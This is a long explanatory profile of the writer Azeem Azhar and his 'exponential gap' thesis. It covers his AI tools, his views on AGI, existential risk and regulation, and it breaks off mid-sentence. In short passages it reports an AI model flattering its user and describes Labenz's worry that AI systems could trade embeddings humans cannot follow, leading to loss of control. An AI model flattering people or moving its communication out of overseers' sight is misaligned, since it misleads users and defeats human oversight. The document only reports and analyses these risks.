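# Azeem Azhar's Exponential View on AI progress, risk and governance

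## Azeem Azhar and his argument that technology outpaces institutions

Azeem Azhar (born 1972) is a British entrepreneur, investor and writer on technology. He has published the newsletter *Exponential View* since 2015, and his first book, *The Exponential Age*, came out in September 2021 (in Britain as *Exponential*). He argues in it that a few widely used technologies now improve by more than 10% a year, compounding for decades, while laws, organisations and habits change slowly. Azhar calls this widening distance the exponential gap and blames it for much of the friction between technology companies and society.

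### From journalism to a research business

Azhar saw his first computer in December 1979, when a neighbour in Lusaka, Zambia, built one from a kit. Two years later, he was living in a small town outside London and had his own Sinclair ZX81. He tells both stories in *The Harbinger*, the first chapter of the book. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, wrote for *The Guardian* and *The Economist*, and headed innovation at Reuters from 2005.

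His best-known company before the newsletter was PeerIndex, which scored social media accounts by their influence on particular topics. Daily Research News' *Brandwatch Buys Social Media Analyst PeerIndex* (2014) reports that Azhar founded it in 2009 with Ditlev Schwanenflügel, a former McKinsey consultant, and Bill Emmott, a former editor of *The Economist*. In his own message about the sale, Azhar wrote that they started in 2010. Brandwatch, a British company that monitors social media, closed the purchase on 16 December 2014 and took on PeerIndex's team of ten. (Some later introductions of Azhar wrongly date the sale to 2015.) Neither side disclosed the price, but Sky News put it at £10 million, or $15.7 million, according to Business Insider's *UK-Based Social Media Monitoring Company Brandwatch Has Acquired PeerIndex* (2014). That would be about four times what investors had put in.

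The newsletter began the next year. AI was among Azhar's subjects early on. He gave a conference talk on it in 2016, and in May 2022 he was still showing audiences how far image generators had come since then, from a crude picture of a baseball player to a convincing Mount Everest made of cake. But it was only one of his subjects. The newsletter had reached 320 issues by the time of the book, according to UK Fundraising's *Exponential*, and the book treats AI as only a part of computing, which is one of its four fields. By late 2026 AI had become more prominent in his work. In *Model Behavior*, an interview on Substack's own site, Azhar and Swedback (2026) pick out issue 576, on whether AI is making people dumb, a piece on whether AI investment is a bubble, and an essay in *The New York Times* that same week on who will pay for the boom if it doesn't burst.

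Azhar also hosts a podcast under the newsletter's name, which *Harvard Business Review* distributes. Its guests have included people from outside AI, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Tony Blair and the economist Kate Raworth, according to Penguin's *Azeem Azhar*. In one episode on AI, Exponential View's *The AI Revolution is Just Beginning (with Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth)*, the two investors behind the annual "State of AI" report discuss new uses of AI in defence and biology, the surge in investment, and how to keep the technology safe. Since September 2023 he has also presented *Exponentially with Azeem Azhar*, a television series and podcast from Bloomberg Originals.

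Exponential View began as Azhar's weekly email and is now a small research house in London. According to Azhar and Swedback, in November 2026 it had about ten staff and nearly 170,000 Substack subscribers, and subscriptions were its largest source of income. It publishes two newsletter editions a week, an annual report called *The State of the AI Economy*, and a weekly letter for professional investors called the *AI Investment Brief*. AI agents do much of its monitoring and data collection.

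Azhar has a financial and reputational stake in his subject. He invests in start-ups, including AI companies, and briefs boards and funds for a living. On his speaker site he writes, "I don't do policy. I do deployment," and the site presents the book as a guide to why technology costs fall faster than markets can price. In 2021, when he was a trustee of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on the ethics of data and AI, he described the same book as a political economy of technology. The two descriptions are compatible but meant for different customers, so it helps to know which group he is addressing.

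### Ten per cent a year, for decades

Azhar begins his argument with the area around his house in north-west London in a 2021 talk to the Business of Software conference, *Azeem Azhar: Exponential Gap*. A map of 1896 shows the site of the house as farmland, with a blacksmith 200 metres away. Some 35 years later, the area had its present layout, with electricity, telephones and cars. He credits the change to three general-purpose technologies: the internal combustion engine, the telephone and electricity. General-purpose technologies are ones that most of the economy can use and that change how people organise work. These three also led to suburbs, the weekend, factory management and road law.

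Azhar thinks the rate at which technology improves is new. He defines an exponential technology as one whose performance for a given price improves by more than 10% a year for many decades. He told the venture capital firm NFX that diesel engines and electricity improved by 1–3% a year at the start of the twentieth century, and only for a few years, while computer chips have improved by 41% a year for fifty years.

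Compounding turns the differences between these percentages into much larger gaps over time. If performance per dollar grows by a share r each year, it multiplies by (1 + r)^t over t years and doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years. At 10%, it doubles every 7.3 years and grows 17-fold in 30. The rates below are Azhar's, with the upper end of his range used in the first and third rows. The other figures are calculated from those rates, assuming they hold.

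| Technology | Improvement per year | Time to double | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel engines, electricity (early 1900s) | 3% | 23 years | 1.3× | 2.4× |
| Azhar's threshold | 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6× | 17× |
| Solar power, battery storage | 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2× | 240× |
| 3D printing | 29% | 2.7 years | 13× | 2,100× |
| Computer chips | 41% | 2.0 years | 31× | 30,000× |

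*The Harbinger* explains that anything growing by a constant proportion is exponential. Strictly speaking, that includes every row, even the diesel engine at 3%. The 10% line separates fast growth from slow, but it is mathematically arbitrary.

Azhar applies the label to four fields, of which computing is the familiar one. In energy, he cites battery packs, whose price fell by roughly 20% a year, from about $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 towards $100 by 2021. (This is consistent, since ten years of 20% cuts leave 11% of the starting price.) In biology, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from hundreds of millions of dollars to just under $1,000 by 2018. The case is weaker for manufacturing, by which he means 3D printing. Azhar calls it the most nascent of the four, and in 2021 he still described its uses as niche.

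### Why some things keep getting cheaper

Azhar gives three drivers, and the most important is learning by doing. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright studied aircraft production and found that each doubling of the total number of airframes built cut the cost of the next one by about 15%. As Azhar tells it, bulk buying of materials did not explain this; the engineers were finding better ways to do the work. The relationship, now called Wright's law, is

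C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b), with b = −log₂(1 − L)

where x is the number of units made so far, C₁ the cost of the first one, and L the learning rate, the share by which cost falls with each doubling. After n doublings the cost is C₁ · (1 − L)^n. Take a learning rate of 20%. Ten doublings, about a thousand times the original output, leave 0.8^10, or about 11% of the original cost. At Wright's 15% they leave about 20%.

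Azhar prefers Wright's law to Moore's law, the observation that chips double in power for the same cost every 18 to 24 months. Moore's law describes one industry, and he calls it a "social fact" because chipmakers and their suppliers treated it as a target and worked together to hit it. Wright's law explains why costs fall, and it applies to wind turbines as well as chips. It also allows for the effect of policy. German subsidies raised demand for solar panels, Chinese manufacturers made more of them, and the cost came down.

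The second driver is standardisation, which lets engineers recombine parts that others have already improved. His example is satellites, which used to be bespoke machines weighing about three tonnes. Once builders adopted a standard format, the CubeSat, they could use light consumer components, and a satellite might weigh a few kilograms. Makers of modular products also learn faster, since a company that grows a hundredfold by making a hundred copies gets the repeated practice that Wright's law depends on, while one that builds a single unit a hundred times larger has to solve new problems.

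The third is networks of trade, finance and, above all, information. RSA encryption, which dates from the 1970s, took 20 to 25 years to become commonplace, but a machine-learning method can now go from preprint to tested code in weeks. In the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Azeem Azhar* (2022), the transcript of a Cambridge talk, he describes an Irish school student whose first computer program used techniques that were three years old to read cervical smears more accurately than a typical doctor, at least in the lab.

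Products also reach households faster. The telephone and the car each took more than 50 years to reach 75% of Americans, while the smartphone took under ten, according to Baillie Gifford (2021), an investment firm that interviewed Azhar. Azhar notes that television spread quickly too, because homes already had electricity, and he suggests thinking of it as an app. Such comparisons therefore call for caution, since some of the acceleration comes from later products running on infrastructure built for earlier ones.

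### Why institutions fall behind

Azhar uses "institutions" to mean more than ministries and courts. He includes tax returns and whether teenagers may use their phones at dinner, a question that didn't arise when the family telephone stood in the corridor. Institutions are slow partly on purpose. Azhar points out that the word has a Latin root for standing in place, and that an institution that changed daily would be a fad. People are also poor judges of compounding. In his summary of *The Exponential Age* for the Next Big Idea Club, Azhar writes that they evolved around days and seasons, and that they overestimate fast change at some times and underestimate it at others. Rules also carry the assumptions of the period that produced them. Competition law, for instance, is designed to find harm in rising prices, but many technology companies charge their users nothing.

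Draw technology as an exponential curve and institutions as a straight line, and the exponential gap is the space between them. It widens even if every regulator works as hard as before. Azhar thinks society began to feel the bend in the curve between 2011 and 2015, when smartphones became universal and technology companies started to replace the likes of Exxon and General Electric as the world's largest. He follows the consequences through five areas:

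- markets, where a few companies grow without the old limits on size;
- work, where employers gain power over workers;
- trade, where production moves closer to home;
- conflict, where attacks by software and drone get cheaper;
- politics, where private platforms make rules for public debate.

The two lines in Azhar's picture share no unit. He can measure the upper one in price per transistor, but he offers no comparable measure for the lower one, so whether the gap grew in a given year is a matter of judgement. Sreevas Sahasranamam, in a review that Open Forum republished, writes that advances such as AI have only widened the gap since 2021. That seems likely, but there is no measurement to check it against. Azhar comes closest to providing one with labour's share of national income, which he says fell by about ten percentage points over forty years in the richer Western countries. He attributes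 two thirds of the fall to exponential technologies and the processes around them. But he told McKinsey's *Author Talks* that the trend had been running for nearly fifty years, so it began long before the bend he describes.

If Azhar is right, the gap can be narrowed by slowing technology or by helping institutions adapt faster. He thinks slowing technology is close to impossible, because knowledge can't be withdrawn once it has spread and a country that abstains loses to competitors. Such a country also gives up real benefits, such as the fall in the carbon intensity of Britain's economy. So he wants institutions to adapt faster, and he offers three values for designing them: flexibility, resilience, and what he calls commonality, meaning shared goals and wide participation. His example of flexibility is the regulatory sandbox, in which financial regulators, including Singapore's, let start-ups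 experiment under lighter rules. In return, the start-ups tell the regulator what they are doing, which helps it work out which rules need to change.

The book also proposes more specific reforms, which Drone Wars' *Reclaiming the technology juggernaut* (2021) lists as transparency about how platforms and their algorithms work, interoperability so that users can take their profiles elsewhere, a digital bill of rights, and a data commons that holds data in trust for general benefit. Azhar also supports collective action by workers. The four reforms all concern computing, specifically platforms and data, which leaves only the three values to cover biology, energy and manufacturing.

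### Objections

In *We should beware "the lure of the exponential"* (2021), a response to Azhar's thesis and a podcast about it, the futurist Andrew Curry argues that most technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth accelerates up to a midpoint and then slows. He says people who write about exponential change mistake the steep middle of the curve for a permanent condition. Chipmaking is already under strain, he says, because the cost of a fabrication plant doubles with each generation. He adds that rapid growth also produces side effects that slow further growth.

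Azhar answers that when one route closes, industry finds another. In 2021 he noted that people had been announcing the end of Moore's law for at least 15 years. If transistors stop shrinking, computing power can still get cheaper through new chip designs, cloud computing or perhaps quantum machines. On this view, the long exponential is a series of S-curves, each starting before the last one flattens. His evidence is mixed. He cites a 300,000-fold rise between 2013 and 2018 in the computing used by the most advanced machine-learning models, but that figure measures how much computing people bought, which can rise through higher spending alone. In the same talk he admitted that the price of sequencing a genome had stopped falling, which he attributed to competition in the market.

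Part of Curry's point follows from Wright's law, which ties improvement to cumulative output rather than to time. With a 20% learning rate, a technology clears Azhar's 10% threshold only while its cumulative output doubles at least every 2.3 years or so. Once a market fills up, doublings take longer, and the yearly improvement falls below 10% even if engineers learn as much per doubling as before. The thesis therefore depends on a steady supply of new demand. Computing has had one. Azhar told McKinsey that the AI boom of 2011 to 2015 created enormous demand for new chips, and companies responded. It is unclear whether 3D printing will have one too. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on AI forecasts that does not concern Azhar, argues that anyone who predicts a trend will level off ought to have a model of why. Curry names some constraints but does not say when they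 will take effect, while Azhar offers a mechanism for continued improvement but does not forecast the demand it depends on.

Curry's other objection seems harder to answer. He borrows from the writer Stewart Brand the idea that a civilisation has fast and slow layers, and that the slow ones are supposed to be slow because they hold the power and absorb the shocks. Regulation catches up in the end, as the argument over technology monopolies already showed in 2021. Azhar partly agrees. He told his Cambridge audience that institutions need some rigidity to be institutions at all. The two men differ over how much harm the delay does. In Azhar's own history of the car, the first regulations came in the 1890s and seatbelt rules only from the 1960s, so the law did catch up, but after some seventy years of accidents. Brand's layers explain why the system survives such a delay, though that is less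 comfort to the people who live through it.

Azhar may also have chosen his examples from technologies that succeeded. He raises this objection himself, noting that large nuclear reactors and Boeing's airliners have not become cheaper. The airliners are an awkward example because Wright found his law in aircraft factories. Azhar's explanation is modularity, which solar panels have and reactors lack. This is a real test, since someone could apply it to a new technology in advance. But he also concedes that learning rates are hard to know beforehand, so calling a technology exponential is much safer when there are decades of data on it. In *Exponential*, a mixed review, Brian Clegg (2021) values the book's ideas but finds its writing dull, and he notes that Azhar sometimes over-promises on what technology will deliver any time soon.

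Reviewers mostly clear Azhar of determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society can only adapt. Flint, in *A tech evangelist with soul*, quotes the book's claim that technologies "are artefacts built by people", who build their own preferences into them, and Drone Wars praises the same passages. Azhar explicitly rejects determinism. Yet he told NFX that the technology industry's products "were going to happen anyway", and he has written that the pace of change seems almost set. He reconciles these positions by arguing that nobody can do much about the speed of change, but that values and stories influence its direction. He believes Greta Thunberg's campaign, for example, helped move venture capital towards climate technology.

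His own evidence suggests that people can change the speed of technology too. Germany accelerated solar power by paying for it, and Moore's law held because the chip industry decided that it should. If buyers and governments can speed up a technology, they can presumably slow one down by withholding demand. That would be costly and would work only if rivals did the same, but this is a serious practical difficulty rather than a law of technology.

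Azhar's remedies drew the mildest criticism, though it was perhaps the most deserved. Clegg doubted that they go far enough. Drone Wars found the vision attractive but short of detail on how to achieve it, and expected both the technology giants and governments to resist. When someone in Cambridge asked what makes institutions grow, Azhar repeated his three values and added that rules should rest on principles, because non-experts can follow a principle even when they don't understand the technology. He hoped to give a more detailed answer in a second book.

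## What he says about AI capability, AGI and existential risk

Azhar forms his view of AI mostly by working with it. In *Talking With Azeem Azhar* (2026), a June interview by the economist Paul Krugman, he said he gives chatbots draft passages from the new book he is writing and asks how Krugman would criticise them. His account of what the tools can do is detailed and recent. He has said much less about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he seems to have taken no public position on human extinction.

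### An agent that breaks every few days

His most ambitious tool is an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. He named it R. Mini Arnold, after Isaac Asimov's robots, whose names start with R, and the good Terminator Arnold Schwarzenegger played in the second film. Azhar sends it requests by WhatsApp or email. It can browse the web, check LinkedIn and Twitter, and search his collection of research papers, to which he can add 100 a month from JSTOR, an archive of academic journals. It can also draw on his speaking calendar, investments, essays and taste in music to relate its answers to his current work.

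The economic historian Paul David studied why electrification took some 35 years to raise productivity after the Pearl Street power station opened in New York. In one request, Azhar asked R. Mini Arnold what had determined the delay. It set up a team of sub-agents with the personalities of key economists, which searched Azhar's stored papers as well as the usual sources. The answer had more structure than he would expect from ChatGPT. He often sends a question like this while walking through an airport and has the result by the time he is on the plane.

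Azhar calls the agent "incredibly brittle" and says it breaks every four or five days and sometimes disappears for six or seven hours. He compares it to a decent but slightly temperamental graduate student, and thinks it is only a marginal improvement on using ChatGPT directly.

He attributes the unreliability of AI models to the way developers make them. He says developers have no good theory of how to build a model, so they grow it "almost like in a petri dish" and nudge it towards the shape they want. A new version can therefore do worse than the last one on some of the twenty or thirty public tests that companies use. In spring 2026, a new version of Anthropic's model, Claude, flattered him so much that he went back to ChatGPT, a problem he might not have learned about from the test scores.

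Judging AI from use can miss some of its progress, though. Azhar says that software developers built these tools around a programmer's day, which doesn't match how he thinks through problems, and he sometimes has to ask the models what he could use them for. His work is research and writing, so he sees less of AI's progress in programming. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. A columnist who relied on an agent like R. Mini Arnold to judge AI might well underestimate it.

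Azhar says in his interview with Swedback that his team spends about $10,000 a month on AI tools. Three quarters of that pays for tokens, the units of text that models read and write, and the rest pays for subscriptions. In *The lantern and the flame* (2026), a newsletter from March, he put the volume at roughly 100 million tokens a day. If the volume was still the same in November, the team paid about $2.50 per million tokens.

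The team's research system, Prism, stores and indexes what its members read, from tweets to academic papers, so that anyone can search it. Its main purpose is to keep the team's writing consistent. If Exponential View praises self-driving cars and later criticises them, Azhar wants the writer to acknowledge the change of view. A companion system called House Views records what the team already believes, for instance about learning curves, so that new arguments can be tested against it. This should catch contradictions, but not a mistake the team has made all along. Azhar has also built AI personas modelled on outside thinkers, such as the investor Vinod Khosla, and each scans hundreds of items a week for him. The personas widen what he sees, but they are still some way from replacing debate with the people they imitate.

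Some of the tools he has abandoned are also evidence of progress. The team stopped updating its prompt library because models now cope with slightly incoherent instructions. A one-line request to a chatbot replaced a program Azhar had built to watermark charts. He also built an elaborate thesaurus that explained how near-synonyms differed, but dropped it because it interrupted the writer's thinking.

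### Why he drafts by hand

Azhar starts nearly everything he writes with a fountain pen, or with a dictated note when he is travelling. He says he has had to use the pen more in the past year because AI models keep improving and "second-guess your thinking if you get to them too quickly".

His practice is a little less strict than that sounds. In March he described an "argument engine", trained on 100,000 words of his own writing, which might point out an unsupported claim before he has finished the paragraph. This is consistent with his warning only if he uses the engine after the handwritten stage. Another tool, the Stylometer, flags slack sentences by comparing them with 60,000 words of his earlier prose.

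These habits rest on a distinction he takes from the researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave. Cognitive offloading means handing over a mental task and losing little by it. Azhar once knew dozens of phone numbers, now knows two, and doesn't miss the others. Cognitive surrender means giving up reasoning itself and accepting what the machine produces. He fears that AI's appeal could make surrender far more common. He protects the time when ideas first arrive, on a walk, in the shower or over a blank sheet of A4, and lets them stay messy for a while.

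Research partly supports the worry. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) conclude that offloading thought to AI can make it harder for people to acquire skills and can erode the skills they have, but that the risk depends on how they use it. They also consider whether basic cognitive abilities might decline less than skills. Azhar's own reading list includes an experiment in which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded brain activity while people wrote essays. Memory-related signals seemed weaker in people who began with ChatGPT and then wrote unaided than in people who did the reverse, according to Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'*. Azhar's routine resembles the second group's. But Kosmyna has stressed that the study did not find that AI makes people stupid, and brain signals during an essay are at best indirect evidence of the quality of a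 writer's ideas over several years. Azhar also has doubts about his arrangement, because he suspects that ten uninterrupted years of thinking would produce something different and perhaps better.

### AGI: soon, but a smaller event at first

AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ. Azhar's clearest known statement on it comes from a two-hour podcast conversation in February 2024. Cognitive Revolution's *Looking Up The AI Exponential with Azeem Azhar*, a summary by the host, Nathan Labenz, reports that Azhar agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AGI would probably come soon and would matter less at first than most people think. The summary doesn't define AGI or give a year, and Azhar doesn't seem to have done either elsewhere, so his prediction can't be checked.

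The rest of the prediction has held up better. In June 2026 he still saw no effect of AI in the productivity statistics, and his reading on electricity suggests why. Firms first fit a new technology into their old processes, and most of the gains come after they replace their equipment and reorganise the work, as Henry Ford did at his Highland Park plant. A similar delay could make the arrival of AGI an anticlimax. Azhar used the comparison to explain AI's slow effect in general, and he may not have had it in mind when he agreed with Altman.

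It fits AI companies less well than other firms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly produce one coherent line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code the major AI companies use. Those companies have reorganised their central activity in a small fraction of Paul David's 35 years. If AI now speeds up the development of AI, capability could advance a long way before the rest of the economy has adjusted to the first version. AGI could still matter less than expected at first, but that period might be short.

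### Cheap models, costly models and science

Azhar has never thought that one model would do everything. He told Krugman that a model able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, would need a lot of resources, and that it would be silly to ask Einstein to send a bill to the finance department. So he expects companies to use many cheap models for routine work and a few costly ones for hard problems, much as airlines sell different classes of seat. He sees this as how an industry matures. What he had just seen at about a dozen Chinese AI labs fits this forecast. Their models were capable and very cheap to run, but the people he met preferred Claude for coding.

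Azhar picked the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a costly task but made no forecast about it. Five months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The top tier of models evidently moves quickly. By Azhar's argument about falling costs, a job that needs an expensive model this year may need only a cheap one a few years later, so companies at the top have to keep finding harder work that somebody will pay for. Azhar asked how the business can last if each new model costs ten times as much and competitors make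 it obsolete within a couple of years, and called this "a really tricky question".

In science, he hopes above all that AI will find connections between fields. He thinks that models, having taken in so much human writing, find deep relationships that people might miss. He suggests that something in battery chemistry might be useful in cardiology, but says nobody knows, because nobody has managed to get those experts to talk to each other. He made a similar case in SuperDataScience's *Exponential Views on AI and Humanity's Greatest Challenges*, where he urged people to think beyond their disciplines and discussed how AI might help with environmental breakdown. Exponential View's podcast has also run an episode titled *Karpathy's autoresearch could make scientists of us all*, about a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Azhar's optimism is plausible, but he gave Krugman no example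 of a discovery that an AI had made by joining two distant fields.

### What he has said about existential risk

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Two public documents drew wide attention to it in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI labs to pause giant experiments. The letter asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts. In May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories included Altman as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honoured researchers. No public response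 by Azhar to either document has come to light, which is only weak evidence about his views because people decline to sign statements for many reasons.

He came closest to the subject in the February 2024 conversation. Its last half hour covers the risks of decentralised AI, control over AI systems, and the need for checks and balances, according to Cognitive Revolution's timestamps. The most specific worry is Labenz's. AI models represent meaning as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. Two systems could exchange these lists directly, which would be more efficient than using words, but people could not follow the exchange. Labenz calls this "the great embedding" and thinks it could lead to a loss of control. He presents the idea as his own and doesn't say whether Azhar shares it.

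Azhar's stated worries from 2026 are closer to daily life. They include cognitive surrender, and he also told Krugman that people are worse off when recommendation algorithms push a constant stream of AI-made slop at them. He co-chairs a World Economic Forum council on complex risks, according to the Manchester Prize's profile of him, but he doesn't appear to have given a probability of extinction or ranked extinction against other harms. He writes more about thinking, work and money, though that may only reflect what his subscribers pay for.

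His emphasis on human responsibility doesn't settle the matter either. "Technology isn't neutral," he said on Singularity Radio, because people always shape and design it. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) uses a related idea to explain why he worries less about AI killing everyone than about some humans using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. Azhar hasn't said that he agrees, and his remark is just as compatible with the fear that people will design something they can't control.

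### Should his own premise worry him more?

Others in the field have been much more explicit. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, as Franzen recounts. This is Hubinger's personal estimate. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year.

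The case for taking the risk seriously doesn't depend on a figure that high. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability by 0.1% (he must mean percentage points), they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That is 0.001 times a world population of over eight billion. The argument's weak point is the assumed reduction, since nobody knows whether a given piece of research would achieve it. Still, the argument gives people who are unsure a reason to study the question, even if they think extinction unlikely.

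Another part of the case comes from Azhar's own thesis. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow tree, who needs a whole day to say hello, while AI moves at the speed of the hobbits trying to rouse him. This is essentially the exponential gap, and Amodei treats it as grounds for urgency. The law caught up with the car only after decades of accidents, and the regulatory sandboxes Azhar favours also let institutions learn as they go. Learning this way works if people survive the early mistakes. If AI could cause even one irreversible disaster, the safeguards have to exist beforehand, and a widening gap makes this less likely. Azhar also believes slowing technology is close to impossible, which would rule out the most obvious way to gain time.

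The exponential premise doesn't by itself imply a risk of extinction, however. It concerns performance for a given price, and it also holds for solar panels, which pose no such risk. To expect extinction, one must also believe that AI becomes harder to control as it becomes more capable, and that methods of control improve too slowly to keep up. Azhar has conceded that developers have no good theory of how to build their models. If that is right, they will struggle to guarantee how a much stronger model will behave. He could switch to another product when Claude became too flattering, but that remedy wouldn't work for a system that had already escaped control.

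R. Mini Arnold breaks every four or five days, which is somewhat reassuring about the present risk of an AI takeover. But it is one home-made agent in mid-2026, and Azhar has warned for years against judging a fast-improving technology by its current faults.

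## What he says about regulation, AI companies and US–China competition

Azhar has applied the exponential gap to policy unevenly. He has studied American export controls on China in detail, partly by visiting the labs they affect. But no dated verdict of his has been found on the EU's AI Act, Britain's approach or the American arrangements for testing models before release, though much of his newsletter is open only to paying subscribers. He discussed AI governance with Nathan Labenz in the February 2024 podcast, and the notes from Cognitive Revolution mention "new governance mechanisms for the AI age", public trust, and the role of government and academia, but don't describe the mechanisms. The European, British and American cases are still useful tests of his claim that institutions fall behind technology.

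### Slow laws and fast powers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI products according to the risk they pose. The Council of the EU approved the final text on 21 May 2024 after three years of negotiation, according to CFG's *The EU AI Act*. Azhar cites a 41% annual improvement in computer chip performance for a given price, which would have compounded to a 2.8-fold increase over those three years. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through the negotiations, so legislators had to fit general-purpose models into a law designed mainly around particular uses.

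This looks like an example of the exponential gap, and a study by Alison Harcourt, Claudio Radaelli and Philipp Trein partly supports that reading. The University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* reports their conclusion that the EU's attempt to anticipate risks and write comprehensive rules made it hard to adapt later. According to the university, a 2026 AI Simplification Act has already replaced the AI Act, in the year the original was supposed to take effect. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* argues more broadly that the AI Act and Europe's data protection law will together make the continent miss the AI transition.

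The best case for legislating early is the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, its harms are hard to foresee, and once they are obvious, the technology is too entrenched to change easily. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper that defends the EU AI Act, uses the dilemma to argue that late regulation often fails to prevent harm. Azhar's history of the car, with its seventy years of accidents before seatbelt rules, is a good example. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see the Act as a move from reactive to proactive regulation, but they question whether the EU can enforce it and whether it will last. Azhar's advice to base rules on principles would help the Act last, because principles go out of date more slowly than technical thresholds. It would help less with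 enforcement, because companies and courts would still have to work out what a principle requires in each case.

Britain relies more on access to AI models than on legislation. Its AI Security Institute has tested models before release by agreement with their developers. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not offered the institute its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, writes that the institute's access had always depended on the goodwill of American companies, and that officials suspect it now depends on the American government's goodwill too. This arrangement can keep up with technology as long as the companies cooperate. The regulatory sandboxes Azhar admires have a firmer basis, because a financial regulator can offer companies lighter rules in exchange for information, and the institute can't because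 it isn't a regulator.

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Officials did this in days, using a power they already had. Harcourt and colleagues call such powers "regulatory leashes" and consider them more binding and easier to enforce than the EU's rules.

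This complicates Azhar's picture of institutions changing slowly and linearly, because a government can keep pace with technology and still make poor decisions. The complaints about the American action had little to do with slowness. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reports the commercial worry stated in the title. Amodei wants AI policy to move faster than Congress usually does, but he also accepts that governments have grave powers and should usually avoid using them hastily.

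Azhar's most recent comment on American politics came on 10 November 2026, after the Democrats won the midterm elections. In *Madness and mayhem*, Azhar (2026) predicted that they would make data centres more expensive and that this would favour the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. This is plausible, since companies that already own many data centres benefit when new ones cost more. He wrote the analysis for readers of his investment letter, which may explain why he judged the policy mainly by its effect on companies.

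### On stage with Sam Altman

On 24 May 2023 Azhar interviewed OpenAI's Sam Altman on stage at University College London (UCL). Margaret McCabe, founder of the education company Debate Mate, and the UCL professors David Barber and Yvonne Rogers later joined them. Altman was touring the world to meet entrepreneurs, students and government leaders. Hundreds of people queued in the street, and a few protesters at the door asked OpenAI to stop developing advanced AI. Vincent (2023) reports in *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause* that one protester, Gideon Futerman, said he hoped Altman was "selling a grift", since exaggerated claims about AI would mean there was less to fear.

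*Is AI a cause for concern?*, a short account of the event, reports that Altman said people were right to worry about AI but that its benefits largely outweighed the concerns. He welcomed regulation as long as there wasn't too much of it, and wanted something between the traditional European and American approaches. The same day, he told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later, he said the company had no plans to leave.

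Altman could favour regulation and still oppose that draft without contradicting himself. But the order of events is a reminder that AI companies bargain over the rules as well as waiting for slow institutions to catch up, and that a popular product gives them leverage. Azhar later asked Altman about politics, education and inequality in *What Future for AI?*, an episode of his Bloomberg series *Exponentially with Azeem Azhar*.

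Six months after the London event, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within five days. Nothing Azhar wrote about the dismissal at the time has come to light, but his newsletter has since examined one of the relationships that constrain OpenAI, its partnership with Microsoft. The 16 May 2026 issue of Exponential View described the partnership as a profitable marriage, "if not an entirely happy one". Microsoft had invested $13 billion and received more than $30 billion in revenue. OpenAI had spent $23 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and was the largest customer of Azure's AI business. Azhar's team estimated that OpenAI supplied up to 60% of Azure's AI revenue. The companies had just ended their exclusive arrangement.

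These figures suggest that whoever sits on OpenAI's board, the company has had limited freedom to act against its main supplier of computing power. They also overstate Microsoft's gains a little, because they measure revenue rather than profit and some of the money was presumably Microsoft's own investment coming back as cloud fees.

### Scarce chips and the "efficiency moat"

Export controls are meant to slow a technology down, which Azhar considers close to impossible. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Azhar spent eight days in China in spring 2026 with a group of writers and researchers, then wrote an essay with Hannah Petrovic, a researcher at Exponential View. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), an authorised and slightly abridged Chinese translation of the essay, lists 14 AI and robotics organisations the group visited, including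 DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance.

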